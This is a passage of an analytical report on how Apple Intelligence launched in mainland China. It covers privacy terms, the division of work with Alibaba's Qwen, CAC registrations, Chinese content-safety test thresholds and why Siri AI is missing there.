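- **Separate consent.** A company that passes personal information to another company must name the recipient and get consent specifically for that. Sensitive information, such as health or financial details, also needs separate consent when consent is the legal basis.
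- **Limited storage.** A company may keep information only for the shortest time its purpose requires, unless another law sets a different period.
- **Access and deletion.** People can ask for a copy of their information and, in certain cases, have it deleted.

A pop-up that names Qwen before Siri sends a question fits the rule on separate consent well. A short pop-up can't hold everything the law requires in a notice, so the details, including the storage period, should be in a longer document. That document would be a better source than the press statements for how long Alibaba keeps a PDF.

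The law also bars a company from refusing a service because someone withholds consent, unless the service needs the information. If only a server can answer a question and the user won't send it there, Siri can reasonably leave it unanswered. The compulsory account is harder to justify under this exception, since ChatGPT can answer Siri's questions without one, though other Chinese rules on identifying users may apply.

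China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also prohibit providers from illegally keeping questions and usage records that identify a user, or illegally passing them on. Because the rules prohibit only illegal storage, providers can still keep data when another rule permits it or the user has agreed to it, such as a chat history.

A user may have to deal with two companies to exercise these rights. Apple's Chinese privacy policy lets people withdraw consent and ask to see or delete their data, with exceptions such as records the law requires Apple to keep. The policy covers Apple and companies acting on its behalf. Alibaba runs Qwen under its own name and with its own accounts, so a user probably has to ask Alibaba to delete a Qwen conversation.

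Chinese law requires a parent's or guardian's consent to handle the personal information of anyone under 14. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, ChatGPT users must be at least 13 or the local minimum age. The reports on the Chinese beta don't mention an age limit for Qwen.

### Does the Chinese release use Private Cloud Compute?

If 爱范儿 is right that the first Chinese features all run on the phone, the data they use apparently doesn't leave it. Apple confirms that Image Playground, which the Chinese release lacks, sends descriptions to Private Cloud Compute. The servers keep nothing after returning a result, though Apple can record the request's approximate size, the feature involved and the time it took.

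Apple publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers so that outside researchers can inspect it instead of relying only on Apple's word. Phones encrypt requests so that only servers running published software can read them. The reports on Qwen describe no comparable system. In *Apple Intelligence Turns To Alibaba's Qwen In China*, Saleem (July 2026) guessed that Apple would reserve Private Cloud Compute for its own models, and no later report contradicts this.

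BGR expected Apple's iCloud partner in China to support server features there. Apple's list of affiliated companies identifies this partner as 云上艾珀 (GCBD), a company in Guizhou. There is no evidence that GCBD processes AI requests in the beta.

A feature can run on the phone and still contact Apple. Outside China, phones can fetch ready-made Genmoji for common phrases, using encryption that hides the phrase from Apple. People who agree to share device analytics may also contribute to statistics about how they use Apple Intelligence. Apple hasn't said whether the Chinese version does either of these things, but neither would give Apple the text of an email.

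### How ChatGPT's terms differ

Outside China, the terms for ChatGPT depend on whether the user connects an account. The Qwen column combines Alibaba's statement with what testers and reporters found.

| | ChatGPT without an account | ChatGPT with an account | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing linked to the Apple account | The ChatGPT account | A Qwen account or a sign-in through Apple |
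| Storage | Forbidden unless the law requires it | OpenAI may log requests, files and history | No limit reported |
| Training | Forbidden | Possible, depending on the user's settings | Forbidden, according to Alibaba |
| IP address | Hidden from OpenAI | Hidden from OpenAI | Unknown |

Someone who wants to leave as little trace as possible of an embarrassing medical question is better off using ChatGPT without an account. The Chinese release has no equivalent option.

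When users sign in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on their requests, depending on the account's settings. Alibaba stated no exception for users with a Qwen account, so its promise on training is stronger. OpenAI's terms are easier to assess, though, because Apple has published them in a dated document that distinguishes between signed-in and signed-out use.

### Example: a confidential contract

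Suppose a purchasing manager has a 12-page supply contract as a PDF. The manager copies one long clause into Notes, selects it and uses Writing Tools to make it more concise. According to 爱范儿, Apple's model does this on the phone. Alibaba receives nothing, and Apple can't read the clause. But if Notes syncs with iCloud, a copy will go to iCloud's servers, as with any other note.

The manager then asks Siri whether the PDF lets the supplier raise prices next year. Siri suggests using Qwen. If the manager refuses, the contract stays on the phone and Siri doesn't answer the question. If the manager agrees, Qwen needs the text of the contract. A price clause could be on any page, so the phone may well send the whole document. At 500 words a page, that is 6,000 words, including the prices, the signers' names and perhaps a bank account number.

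Alibaba has promised not to train on those 6,000 words, but the manager may already have broken the contract by sharing them. Confidentiality clauses usually forbid sharing the text with outsiders, whatever they do with it, so turning Qwen off the next day wouldn't undo any breach.

A safer approach is to find the price clause with an ordinary word search, replace the names and figures, and ask Qwen about that clause alone. If the clause has 150 words, Qwen receives 2.5% of the contract. Its answer could be wrong if another clause changes the meaning of this one, so the manager would still need to read the rest or ask a lawyer.

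## Did Chinese regulation require this division?

Chinese regulation explains part of the division. Companies have to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but registration isn't reserved for Chinese companies. Apple's service has had its own registration since July 2026. Apple needed a Chinese partner mainly to do what ChatGPT does abroad, because ChatGPT is unavailable in mainland China. No published rule explains why Apple's model edits existing text while Qwen writes new text.

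### What the 2023 rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). The CAC and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The definition doesn't distinguish between phones and data centres, so running a model on the iPhone doesn't exempt it.

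Article 17 requires registration for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", which roughly means services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, as 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The requirement is broader in practice than the quoted phrase suggests. Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, describes registration as necessary for any company offering generative AI services.

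The Chinese term is 备案, which literally means putting something on file. English-language reports call it registration, approval or a licence. It works much like a licence, because the regulator has to accept the filing before the company can launch.

A company offering its own model registers it with the CAC, while a company whose app calls a model that is already registered can record the app with a local office. By the end of June 2025, the CAC had registered 439 services and local offices had recorded 233 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). If Apple had used Qwen for everything, it might have been able to record with a local office, but it put its own models on the phone and so took on the full registration.

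### The seven phone services registered in July 2026

On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced the registration of Apple's service and six other phone services. Its notice, reprinted in 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), describes all seven as on-device services. 新浪网 listed their names.

| Phone brand | Registered service |
|---|---|
| Apple | Apple 智能 (Apple Intelligence) |
| Huawei | 华为小艺AI大模型 |
| OPPO | AndesGPT大模型 |
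| vivo | vivo蓝心端侧大模型 |
| Xiaomi | 小米澎湃AI |
| Samsung | 盖乐世AI (Galaxy AI) |
| Nubia, a ZTE brand | 努比亚豆包手机大模型 |

This was the first time the CAC had cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). 李's *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (2026) notes that earlier notices had not singled out on-device services. The new notice also tied each service to one brand of phone.

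Registration didn't mean the features were ready, as an industry source told 新京报 on the day of the notice. The first beta came almost four months after the registration. OPPO told the newspaper that its own filing was a routine step to comply with the rules.

The registration covers particular kinds of device, and Apple's July entry was for phones only. On 9 November, the Shanghai internet regulator announced that Apple had completed the filing for tablets and laptops too, 凤凰网 reported. That removes one obstacle to a release on the iPad and MacBook, although Apple still has to finish the software and choose a date. The announcement didn't mention the Vision Pro, which Alibaba had included in its July statement about Qwen.

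The word "on-device" in the July notice may matter as much as the kind of device. If Apple wanted to run its larger models on its own servers in China, it would probably have to extend this registration or obtain another. The wording fits 爱范儿's account, in which Apple's part of the first release runs entirely on the phone. Apple and Alibaba may have divided the work this way partly because Apple had a registration for models on the phone and Alibaba already had one for Qwen.

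### What the October clearance added

In October, several outlets reported a second approval, this time for Alibaba's models. Tate (2026), in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, described it as coming just in time for the iPhone Duo. The reports were based on network access licences from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms equipment. Phones need such a licence to connect to Chinese networks.

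Apple renewed the licences for several iPhones on 29 September, adding the registration numbers of three AI services, according to 凤凰网's *国行iPhone 15 Pro及以上机型新增Apple智能和通义千问备案，支持机型与Apple智能吻合* (2026):

- Apple Intelligence: Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057
- Tongyi Wanxiang: Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024
- Tongyi Qianwen: ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901

The iPhone 15 Pro and later models received the new entries, but the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus did not. This matches the list of phones that can run Apple Intelligence.

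China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) described all three models as "newly filed". This is misleading, because the CAC had registered Apple's service in July, and the numbers for Alibaba's models appear to contain dates from 2023 and 2024. The new step connected existing registrations to particular phones. It shows that Apple and the ministry had paired Alibaba's models with the iPhone, but it was not a new assessment of the models' safety.

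Apple's number also contains what looks like a date, 16 June 2025, although the CAC registered the service on 8 July 2026. That date may be when the Shanghai office accepted the application. If so, the review took nearly 13 months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Date in Tongyi Qianwen's registration number |
| 9 October 2024 | Date in Tongyi Wanxiang's number |
| 16 June 2025 | Date in Apple's number |
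| 8 July 2026 | Apple completes its registration for phones |
| 15 July 2026 | The CAC publishes the list of seven phone services |
| 29 September 2026 | Apple renews the iPhone licences with the three numbers |
| 9 November 2026 | Shanghai announces the addition of tablets and laptops |

Baidu's language model, Ernie, has no number on these licences, even though reports in July had named Baidu as a partner. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026), for example, quotes a South China Morning Post article that calls both Alibaba and Baidu technical partners. Ernie is most likely missing because Baidu supplies only image search in the first release. Image search finds existing pictures and doesn't generate anything, so it may not need a generative AI registration.

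### Are only Chinese companies' models allowed?

Many articles claim that the Chinese government required Apple to use Chinese models. BGR attributed this claim to Bloomberg's reporting in February 2025. iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns* said that Apple had to work with a Chinese AI company because China bans ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* described a looser requirement that foreign companies use "domestically approved models", which can include an American model if the CAC registers it.

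#### What the law requires

The Interim Measures do not require a model's developer to be Chinese. Article 23 requires foreign-invested AI services to follow the laws on foreign investment, which would be unnecessary if the Measures excluded those services. Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies block services from abroad that break Chinese rules. An American company can therefore apply to register a model, but it can't avoid registration by keeping its servers abroad.

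Foreign ownership creates more difficulty for servers than for software on a phone. China has long restricted foreign investment in telecoms and online services, though it has relaxed some limits in recent years. Foreign companies commonly offer cloud services through a local operator, as Apple does with iCloud. An on-device model avoids much of this problem because the customer's phone does the computing.

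TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document on how providers should assess their services, required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose one that was already registered. The registered models were overwhelmingly Chinese at the time, so a phone maker building on someone else's model had little choice but to pick a Chinese one. The rule didn't prevent a foreign company from registering its own model.

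#### What regulators have approved

Apple's registration is the best evidence against the claim that Chinese regulation required this division. It names Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), a Chinese subsidiary of Apple, and Alibaba's models are registered under separate numbers. Samsung is on the same list, and MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) reported that the two foreign companies had registered alongside their Chinese rivals. The industry analyst 丁少将 told 新京报 that the list showed regulators treating domestic and foreign brands alike.

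But a registration in a phone maker's name doesn't prove that the phone maker trained the model. The Nubia service has Doubao in its name, which is ByteDance's AI brand. Samsung's registration shows that a foreign company can be the registered provider, but it is weak evidence that regulators accept foreign models, because Samsung has used Baidu's technology for AI features on its Chinese phones.

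The argument is stronger for Apple because Apple has announced that its own generative models run Apple Intelligence in China. But Reuters reported in August that Apple trained its Chinese model with support from Alibaba. If that support included much of the training data or the safety work, the model would be less purely American than its name suggests. The claim that only Chinese companies' models are allowed is still false as a general rule, but Apple's case doesn't show that regulators would accept an American model with no Chinese involvement.

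Even this result took a long time. A senior CAC official had earlier warned that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local ones, according to MacTech's *Apple has officially partnered with Alibaba to bring Apple Intelligence features* (2025). Device makers that used approved Chinese models could expect a simple process. This was advice about time and effort, but many reports seem to have turned it into a legal ban. For a company deciding what to do in 2024, the difference between a slow process and a ban may have seemed small.

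#### What follows from ChatGPT's absence

ChatGPT is absent because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China and ChatGPT isn't registered there. The lack of registration also affects other companies that try to offer ChatGPT to Chinese users. In July 2023, a major app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the necessary permits. 解石坡 and 赵攀, who quote the notice, don't name the operator, but press reports at the time identified it as Apple.

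So Apple knew well before it announced Apple Intelligence that it couldn't connect Siri to ChatGPT in China. It could find a registered chatbot instead or offer no outside chatbot. The second option was realistic because summaries, editing and Clean Up don't depend on an outside partner. Apple released them in the United States with the first Apple Intelligence features in October 2024 and added ChatGPT only in December.

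After choosing a Chinese chatbot, Apple could still decide how much to use it. For example, it could have offered Qwen in Siri but not in Writing Tools, or let users choose between Qwen and a rival. Instead, it closely copied the ChatGPT arrangement, which suggests that much of the division comes from Apple's existing design. Regulation determined which companies could supply the outside model, but the size and cost of the models better explain which requests are sent to it.

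### How Apple chose Alibaba

Apple first held talks with Baidu. AppleInsider reported that by December 2024 the talks were in trouble because Baidu's models gave poor answers to typical iPhone questions and the companies disagreed about privacy. Baidu wanted more access to user data to improve its results, and Apple refused. Apple then talked to Tencent and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, before choosing Alibaba.

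Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai (蔡崇信), confirmed the choice on 13 February 2025 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to 李, he described Apple as very selective and said it had approached several Chinese companies. MacTech reported at the time that Apple and Alibaba had already submitted jointly developed features to the regulator. If that is correct, registration came about 17 months after the first submission, a longer wait than the date in Apple's registration number suggests.

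The dispute with Baidu may also help explain the terms Alibaba later announced. Baidu had wanted to learn from iPhone users' questions and had lost the main role, and Alibaba promised not to train its models on those questions. None of the reports gives the wording of the contract, so it isn't known whether Apple required this promise.

### The accidental activation in March 2026

On 31 March 2026, the day before Apple's 50th anniversary, a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" entry appeared in the settings of some iPhones in mainland China, then disappeared. Online reports had encouraged speculation that the launch had begun, but Apple attributed the entry to a software glitch, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026), which cited National Business Daily.

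The features went live more than three months before Apple had a registration for them, so The Next Web raised the possibility of penalties. None of the later reports mentions a penalty, and the mistake did not prevent the CAC from registering the service in July.

The incident suggests that Apple had working software well before it had permission to release it. By that point, the need for approval was probably delaying the release more than engineering was. But the users who briefly saw the features didn't establish whether the models were the ones Apple later registered or whether any content controls were in place.

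### How regulators test what a model will say

Chinese rules also restrict what the models may produce. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids content that incites people to overthrow the state, endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among other things, and requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. These duties apply to Apple's models as well as Alibaba's.

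The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, gives providers a more specific basis for their security assessments. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers have good reason to follow it when they need the regulator to accept an assessment. It developed from TC260-003 and appears to keep the following thresholds from that document.

| Test | Questions the provider must prepare | Questions in the test | Passing result |
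|---|---|---|---|
| Are ordinary answers acceptable? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The first test covers 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy and business secrets. A model could pass the second test by refusing every question, so the third checks whether it answers legitimate questions on subjects an over-cautious model might avoid, such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups.

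Suppose a model refuses 264 of 300 questions that it should refuse, or 88%. It needs 285 to pass. The developer adds a filter that catches 24 of the 36 it missed, raising the total to 288, or 96%. But if the model alone wrongly refused 6 of 300 harmless questions and the filter blocks another 12, the total is 18, or 6%, and the service fails the third test. The developer then has to make the filter more precise or train the model to better distinguish harmless questions from those it should refuse.

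These tests suit a chatbot better than a tool for editing text. A user of Writing Tools doesn't usually ask a political question, but might paste in a banned passage and ask for a clearer version. Similarly, if someone says something politically sensitive during a phone call, an accurate translation would repeat it, while a filtered one could mislead the listener about what the speaker said. Neither Apple nor the CAC has published how it tested these uses.

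### Is there a filter on Apple's models?

In February 2025, Bloomberg described an Alibaba filter that would have censored the output of Apple's own on-device models. Alibaba would therefore have had a part in Apple's features even when users never chose Qwen. According to BGR's summary, the government's requirements applied only to devices bought in China. The rules that 爱范儿 reported in 2026 also cover some phones bought abroad.

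The Next Web's article on the March activation reported instead that Alibaba's model had to include a real-time filter. A filter on Qwen's servers would check Qwen's output, but it would have no access to the summaries that Apple's model produces on the phone. Evidence of filtering in Qwen therefore doesn't confirm Bloomberg's account of Apple's models.

Putting a filter on the phone would be technically easy. TC260-003 recommended a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated at least once a week. If a typical entry has four Chinese characters of three bytes each, the list takes up about 120 kilobytes, less than a five-thousandth of the space Apple's compressed language model needs. Apple could update the list without replacing the model. But keywords alone would miss indirect phrasing, so the phone would probably also need a small model trained to recognise forbidden subjects.

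Apple could have adapted its existing guardrail models for this purpose, with Alibaba advising on the subjects to cover. That would fit the August report of Alibaba's support and require no Alibaba software on the phone. Apple could also have trained its language model to avoid the forbidden content, which would make a separate filter less important.

Apple's announcement doesn't mention filtering, and early beta testers didn't report trying to edit or translate politically sensitive text. The rules make some form of content control very likely, but it is unknown whether Alibaba supplies it or whether it checks every on-device feature.

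A tester could put a Chinese iPhone in flight mode and ask Writing Tools to rewrite two passages of the same length and style, one on a sensitive political subject and the other on gardening. If it repeatedly refused only the political passages, the filter would have to be on the phone. Repeating the test on a foreign iPhone with its region set outside China would show whether the refusals were specific to the Chinese version. Neither test would identify who wrote the filter.

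### Objections in the United States

American officials objected to the partnership soon after Tsai confirmed it. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the White House and the House of Representatives' committee on China had questioned Apple about what data it would share with Alibaba and what commitments it would make to Chinese regulators. Apple's executives could not answer most of the questions at a meeting with the committee, according to the newspaper.

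The officials worried that the deal would help Alibaba improve its AI, spread chatbots subject to Chinese censorship, and make Apple more dependent on Beijing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, called Alibaba a leading example of China's policy of combining civilian and military technology. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba called the allegation nonsense. Apple doesn't appear to have replied publicly in detail to the objections to the partnership.

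The terms announced in 2026 address some of these concerns better than others. Alibaba receives a request only if the user agrees, and its promise not to train on those requests would limit how much Qwen can learn from iPhone users. But the deal also makes Qwen available in Siri, and users who sign in can continue in Alibaba's own app. Investors evidently saw value in this, since Alibaba's shares rose 4% after the July announcement, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence*.

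The same article mentions a more recent dispute, in which the American AI company Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying abilities from its Claude models on a large scale through distillation. The accusation concerns how Alibaba trains its models and doesn't involve Apple, but it could make the partnership harder to defend in Washington because Apple is helping to distribute those models.

Changing partners would address the concern about censorship least, because a Chinese replacement for Qwen would have to follow the same content rules, which also apply to Apple's own models. Apple could reduce Alibaba's role by removing Qwen from the iPhone, but it would still need to satisfy the CAC to offer summaries and editing.

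## Why is Siri AI missing, and would a jointly trained model change the division?

Apple says Siri AI is missing in China because of regulatory requirements, but hasn't said which ones. The most likely obstacles are Siri AI's servers, some of which are in Google's cloud, and its models, which Apple developed from Google's Gemini. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Apple had trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's support. If that model is the one already on Chinese iPhones, the division of work between Apple's models and Qwen stays the same. A larger version on servers could help Siri act across apps and could take over much of Qwen's work.

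### What Siri AI can do

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026 and added more languages on 26 October, according to Apple's *Newsroom*. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) described three abilities that Siri in China lacks.

| Ability | What Siri AI does | Apple's example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Searches the user's messages, emails, photos and other data | Finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email |
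| Onscreen awareness | Answers questions about what is on the screen | Suggesting a dish after a friend texts about a shared meal |
| App actions | Operates apps for the user | Editing a set of photos and sending them to someone |

爱范儿's *iPhone Siri AI 体验* (2026) compares the overseas and Chinese versions using a poster for a live show. In the overseas version, Siri AI read the date and place and added the show to the calendar. It could then check for clashes and invite a friend. In the Chinese version, Qwen read the poster quite accurately, but the process stopped when the tester asked for a calendar entry.

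So Qwen understood the poster well enough. 爱范儿 blames the Chinese version's limited access to functions inside other apps. A better Qwen model wouldn't fix this by itself, because Apple would still have to let the model use those functions.

Siri AI is far from reliable, though. When the tester asked it to message a friend and create a calendar entry in the same request, it sent the message but didn't create the entry. The old Siri in the Chinese beta also struggled with two tasks in one sentence.

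Siri AI also does the three jobs that Qwen does in China. It answers general questions using the web, drafts new text and answers questions about what the camera sees. If Apple brought it to China unchanged, users would have much less reason to choose Qwen.

### The models and servers behind it

Siri AI uses Apple's third generation of models. Apple lists five of them, three of which run on servers.

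| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Phone, tablet or computer | General language tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's more powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Creating and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning, agentic tool use |

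"Agentic tool use" means a model chooses which software functions to call, and in what order, to complete a task. To invite a friend to the show on the poster, for example, the model might use the calendar, then the contacts list, then Messages. Apple doesn't specify which model handles which Siri request, but AFM 3 Cloud Pro presumably handles the harder tasks of this kind.

Siri AI's index for searching personal data is on the device, and so is the App Toolbox, which Apple lists among the core capabilities Siri AI draws on. But Siri AI also relies on servers, enough that Apple is introducing daily limits on its use with iOS 27.3. Most paid iCloud+ plans will include a larger allowance, according to a November item that accompanies MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* (2026).

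Google supplies Apple with model technology as well as computers. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple's later technical account instead describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports more specifically that Apple distilled them from Gemini models. Apple's models answer Siri's requests, and none of these accounts describes Gemini itself as doing so. Apple says its privacy guarantees also hold in Google's data centres.

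### Apple's stated reason and the likely obstacles

In its June announcement, Apple said only that Siri AI and the other new features will not be available in China "while Apple works through regulatory requirements". Reporters from the business outlet 第一财经 asked Apple in July when the new Siri would launch in China, but Apple had not replied by the time they published.

At its September launch event, Apple listed 16 languages for Siri AI, including Simplified Chinese, but marked mainland China as unsupported, according to 快科技's *苹果全新Siri AI发布* (2026). Language is therefore not the obstacle, and the more likely explanations are all inferences.

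Apple's Chinese registration is for on-device services, so Siri AI would probably need further approval, as well as data centres for its server models. Google Cloud has no data centres in mainland China, so Apple would have to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro in another company's data centres or its own there, or send Chinese users' requests abroad, subject to China's rules on exporting personal information.

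Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China, and the 2024 guidance on safety assessments required any outside foundation model to be registered. It isn't clear whether regulators would count a model distilled from Gemini as built on it. If they would, even the small AFM 3 Core could fail that requirement. Apple's Chinese application appears to date from June 2025, almost seven months before the joint statement with Google, so it probably began with a different model. Apple could have changed the model during the review.

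Apple must get the Chinese government's approval for continuing updates to its models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*. This would be a bigger burden for server models, which companies can otherwise replace at any time.

**Access to apps.** 快科技 expects a longer review because Siri AI has deeper access to the phone than the earlier features. An assistant that reads messages and acts on them raises more questions than a photo editor does.

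The pattern of missing features favours the first two explanations. Apple kept all of June's new Apple Intelligence features out of China, including image tools that don't read anyone's messages. Many of these features use the new models and servers. In the European Union, Siri AI is missing from the iPhone and iPad but available on the Mac, so the models and servers can't be the reason it is missing there. But Apple may have sought Chinese approval for an older set of features first, which would produce the same pattern in China.

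Unfinished software is a weaker explanation, since Siri AI already works in other countries. MacRumors reported that Apple added the first batch of Chinese features to its iPad and Mac test software on 16 November, a week after the Shanghai regulator announced the features' registration. The short gap suggests that Apple had the software nearly ready and was waiting for permission.

### The reported joint model

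The claim that Apple trained its own model for China comes from a Reuters report of 14 August 2026, which Hong Kong's The Standard republished as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said Apple had developed the model in partnership with Alibaba and trained it with Alibaba's support. Reuters didn't specify whether that support meant data, computers, engineers or help with the content rules.

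Reuters called the plan a "dual-track strategy" because Apple would offer its own model as well as Qwen, but said it was unclear what role Apple's model would play alongside the Chinese ones. Neither company answered its questions. MacRumors, PhoneArena and The Next Web repeated the Reuters account, so their articles don't add independent evidence.

Three days later, DoNews relayed a rumour in a one-line summary that Apple would first use Qwen to provide AI that met Chinese rules, then train a stronger foundation model with Alibaba. This version seems to put the joint model later, whereas Reuters described a model that Apple had already trained. The DoNews summary names no source, so it is much weaker evidence.

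Apple has since confirmed that it uses its own models in China, but neither Apple nor Alibaba has publicly confirmed that they trained one together. The customised on-device model that 爱范儿 reported may well be the one Reuters described, because both reports describe an Apple model made for China and ready for this release.

The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* drew a harsher conclusion from the same report, that Apple had handed the "brain" of its Chinese AI to Alibaba and Baidu. The November beta doesn't support this, because most of its features work without Qwen or Baidu. The description better fits Siri's answers to difficult questions, which depend on Alibaba.

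### Analysis: what a joint model could change

The effect of a joint model depends mainly on whether it is the small model already on the phone or a larger future one. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has announced a larger joint model.

| | Small model on the phone | Larger model on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Mostly Apple | Depends on who holds the model and runs the server |
| Location | iPhone | Probably a data centre in China |
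| Personal context | Can stay on the phone | Relevant parts would leave it |
| Qwen | Still useful for harder requests | Could become a minor extra, or part of Siri itself |

#### Control

A company can help train a model without controlling it. If Apple holds the finished weights, registers the service in its own name and distributes the updates, it can keep using the model even after a dispute with Alibaba. Reuters expected a China-specific model to give Apple more control for similar reasons. If Alibaba kept the weights and ran the model on its own servers, Apple would depend on Alibaba for every answer, whichever company's name appeared on the screen.

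Even in the first case, Apple might need Alibaba again for the next version. Regulators would also have to approve the updates in both cases.

#### Personal context

Suppose a user asks when their mother's flight lands. The phone can search its own index and find three relevant messages of 100 words each. A model on the phone could process them there, but to use a server model, the phone would have to send those 300 words. The rest of the archive, about two million words if it holds 20,000 such messages, would stay on the phone. Over a year of questions, though, the messages sent could still reveal a great deal about the user's family.

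Who runs the server therefore matters more than who trained the model. Apple could build a Chinese version of Private Cloud Compute, or Alibaba could run the model under terms like those for Qwen. If Alibaba ran it, the company would receive private messages during normal use of Siri, whereas now Siri sends it only what a user agrees to share.

Alibaba also has personal data. In February 2025, Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones* relayed a report by The Information that Alibaba's shopping and payment records were part of the reason Apple chose it. With access to both companies' data, an assistant could find the coat the user's sister mentioned in a message and order it in the user's usual size. The publicly reported terms for Qwen don't describe combining the two companies' data.

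#### Whether Qwen stays optional

Asking permission each time works when Siri hands over one question at a time. The task with the poster takes at least four steps: reading it, checking the calendar, adding the event and writing to a friend. If Qwen directed those steps, approving each one would be tiresome, so Apple would probably ask once for the whole task or once for all future tasks. Users could still switch Qwen off, but they might lose the new Siri too.

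If Apple's own model directed the steps, Qwen could remain an extra, as it is now. The existing menus suit that outcome. 王智远 points out that "Compose with Qwen" is "Compose with ChatGPT" with only the partner's name changed. Apple could keep that option for people who prefer Qwen's writing, even if its own model could also draft text in China.

Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep Qwen visible. Qwen had 167 million active users in June 2026, compared with 382 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to QuestMobile figures cited by 第一财经. A user who taps the Qwen logo in Siri may become a regular user of Alibaba's app, which is unlikely if Alibaba's work is hidden inside an Apple model. 第一财经 considered it an open question whether the partnership would extend to Siri AI.

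### Assistants from Huawei, Honor and vivo

Chinese phone makers already advertise the kind of assistant that Apple can't yet offer in China. 王 describes three of them:

- **Huawei's Xiaoyi (小艺)** breaks a goal into steps, chooses tools and carries the task through to the end.
- **Honor's YOYO** can work through tasks of a hundred steps or more.
- **vivo's Xiao V (小V)** recognises an address or link that the user circles on the screen, then opens navigation or search.

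vivo also has a three-billion-parameter model for agents that run on the phone, the same number of parameters as AFM 3 Core. It works with pictures as well as text. This suggests that Apple could offer some simple actions in China without any servers, if regulators allowed it. Longer tasks would be harder for a model of this size.

王 describes what these assistants can do but doesn't report any tests, and an assistant that can take many steps isn't necessarily reliable. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. A fair test would be to give each Chinese phone and an iPhone with Siri AI the same everyday tasks and count how many each completes.

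### Is Apple behind, or does control of the phone compensate?

Those who think Apple is behind can cite the Chinese version's failure to create the calendar entry. 王 argues that phone makers used to compete over whether AI could write text or edit pictures, and now compete over whether it can understand what a user wants and do it. Apple's first Chinese release mostly offers the older kind of feature. Siri can give better answers by passing hard questions to Qwen, but the user still has to do most of the work.

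On the other hand, 王 notes that Apple controls the chip, the operating system and the built-in apps, and has close ties with developers. It can add AI to Mail, Messages and Photos, which people already use, so they don't have to learn a new assistant. Some buyers care more about that than about Siri. 时代财经's *苹果Siri“借壳”重生* (2026) quoted one customer in a Beijing shop who paid little attention to which model Siri used, and another for whom AI was a bonus but not a deciding factor. A few interviews don't represent the market, and people already shopping for an iPhone are likely to be satisfied with Apple.

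时代财经 also cites QuestMobile figures showing that people in China used Siri an average of 3.8 times a month, compared with 92.7 times for leading AI apps. This could mean that they don't miss a better Siri, or that they would use Siri more if it did more. The comparison also favors the apps, because their users chose to install them, while every iPhone comes with Siri.

I think Apple's control of the phone compensates well on small jobs such as shortening an email, but not yet on tasks that cross several apps, because the Chinese version doesn't use that control to connect the apps. Even with Siri AI, those tasks would be harder in China than in the United States. Siri AI can search the contents of another company's app only if the developer connects the app to Apple's search index, and a restaurant recommendation from a Chinese friend is more likely to be in Tencent's WeChat than in Messages.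 第一财经 reported that Tencent plans to put its own AI agent into WeChat. Tencent therefore has little reason to help Siri do the same job.
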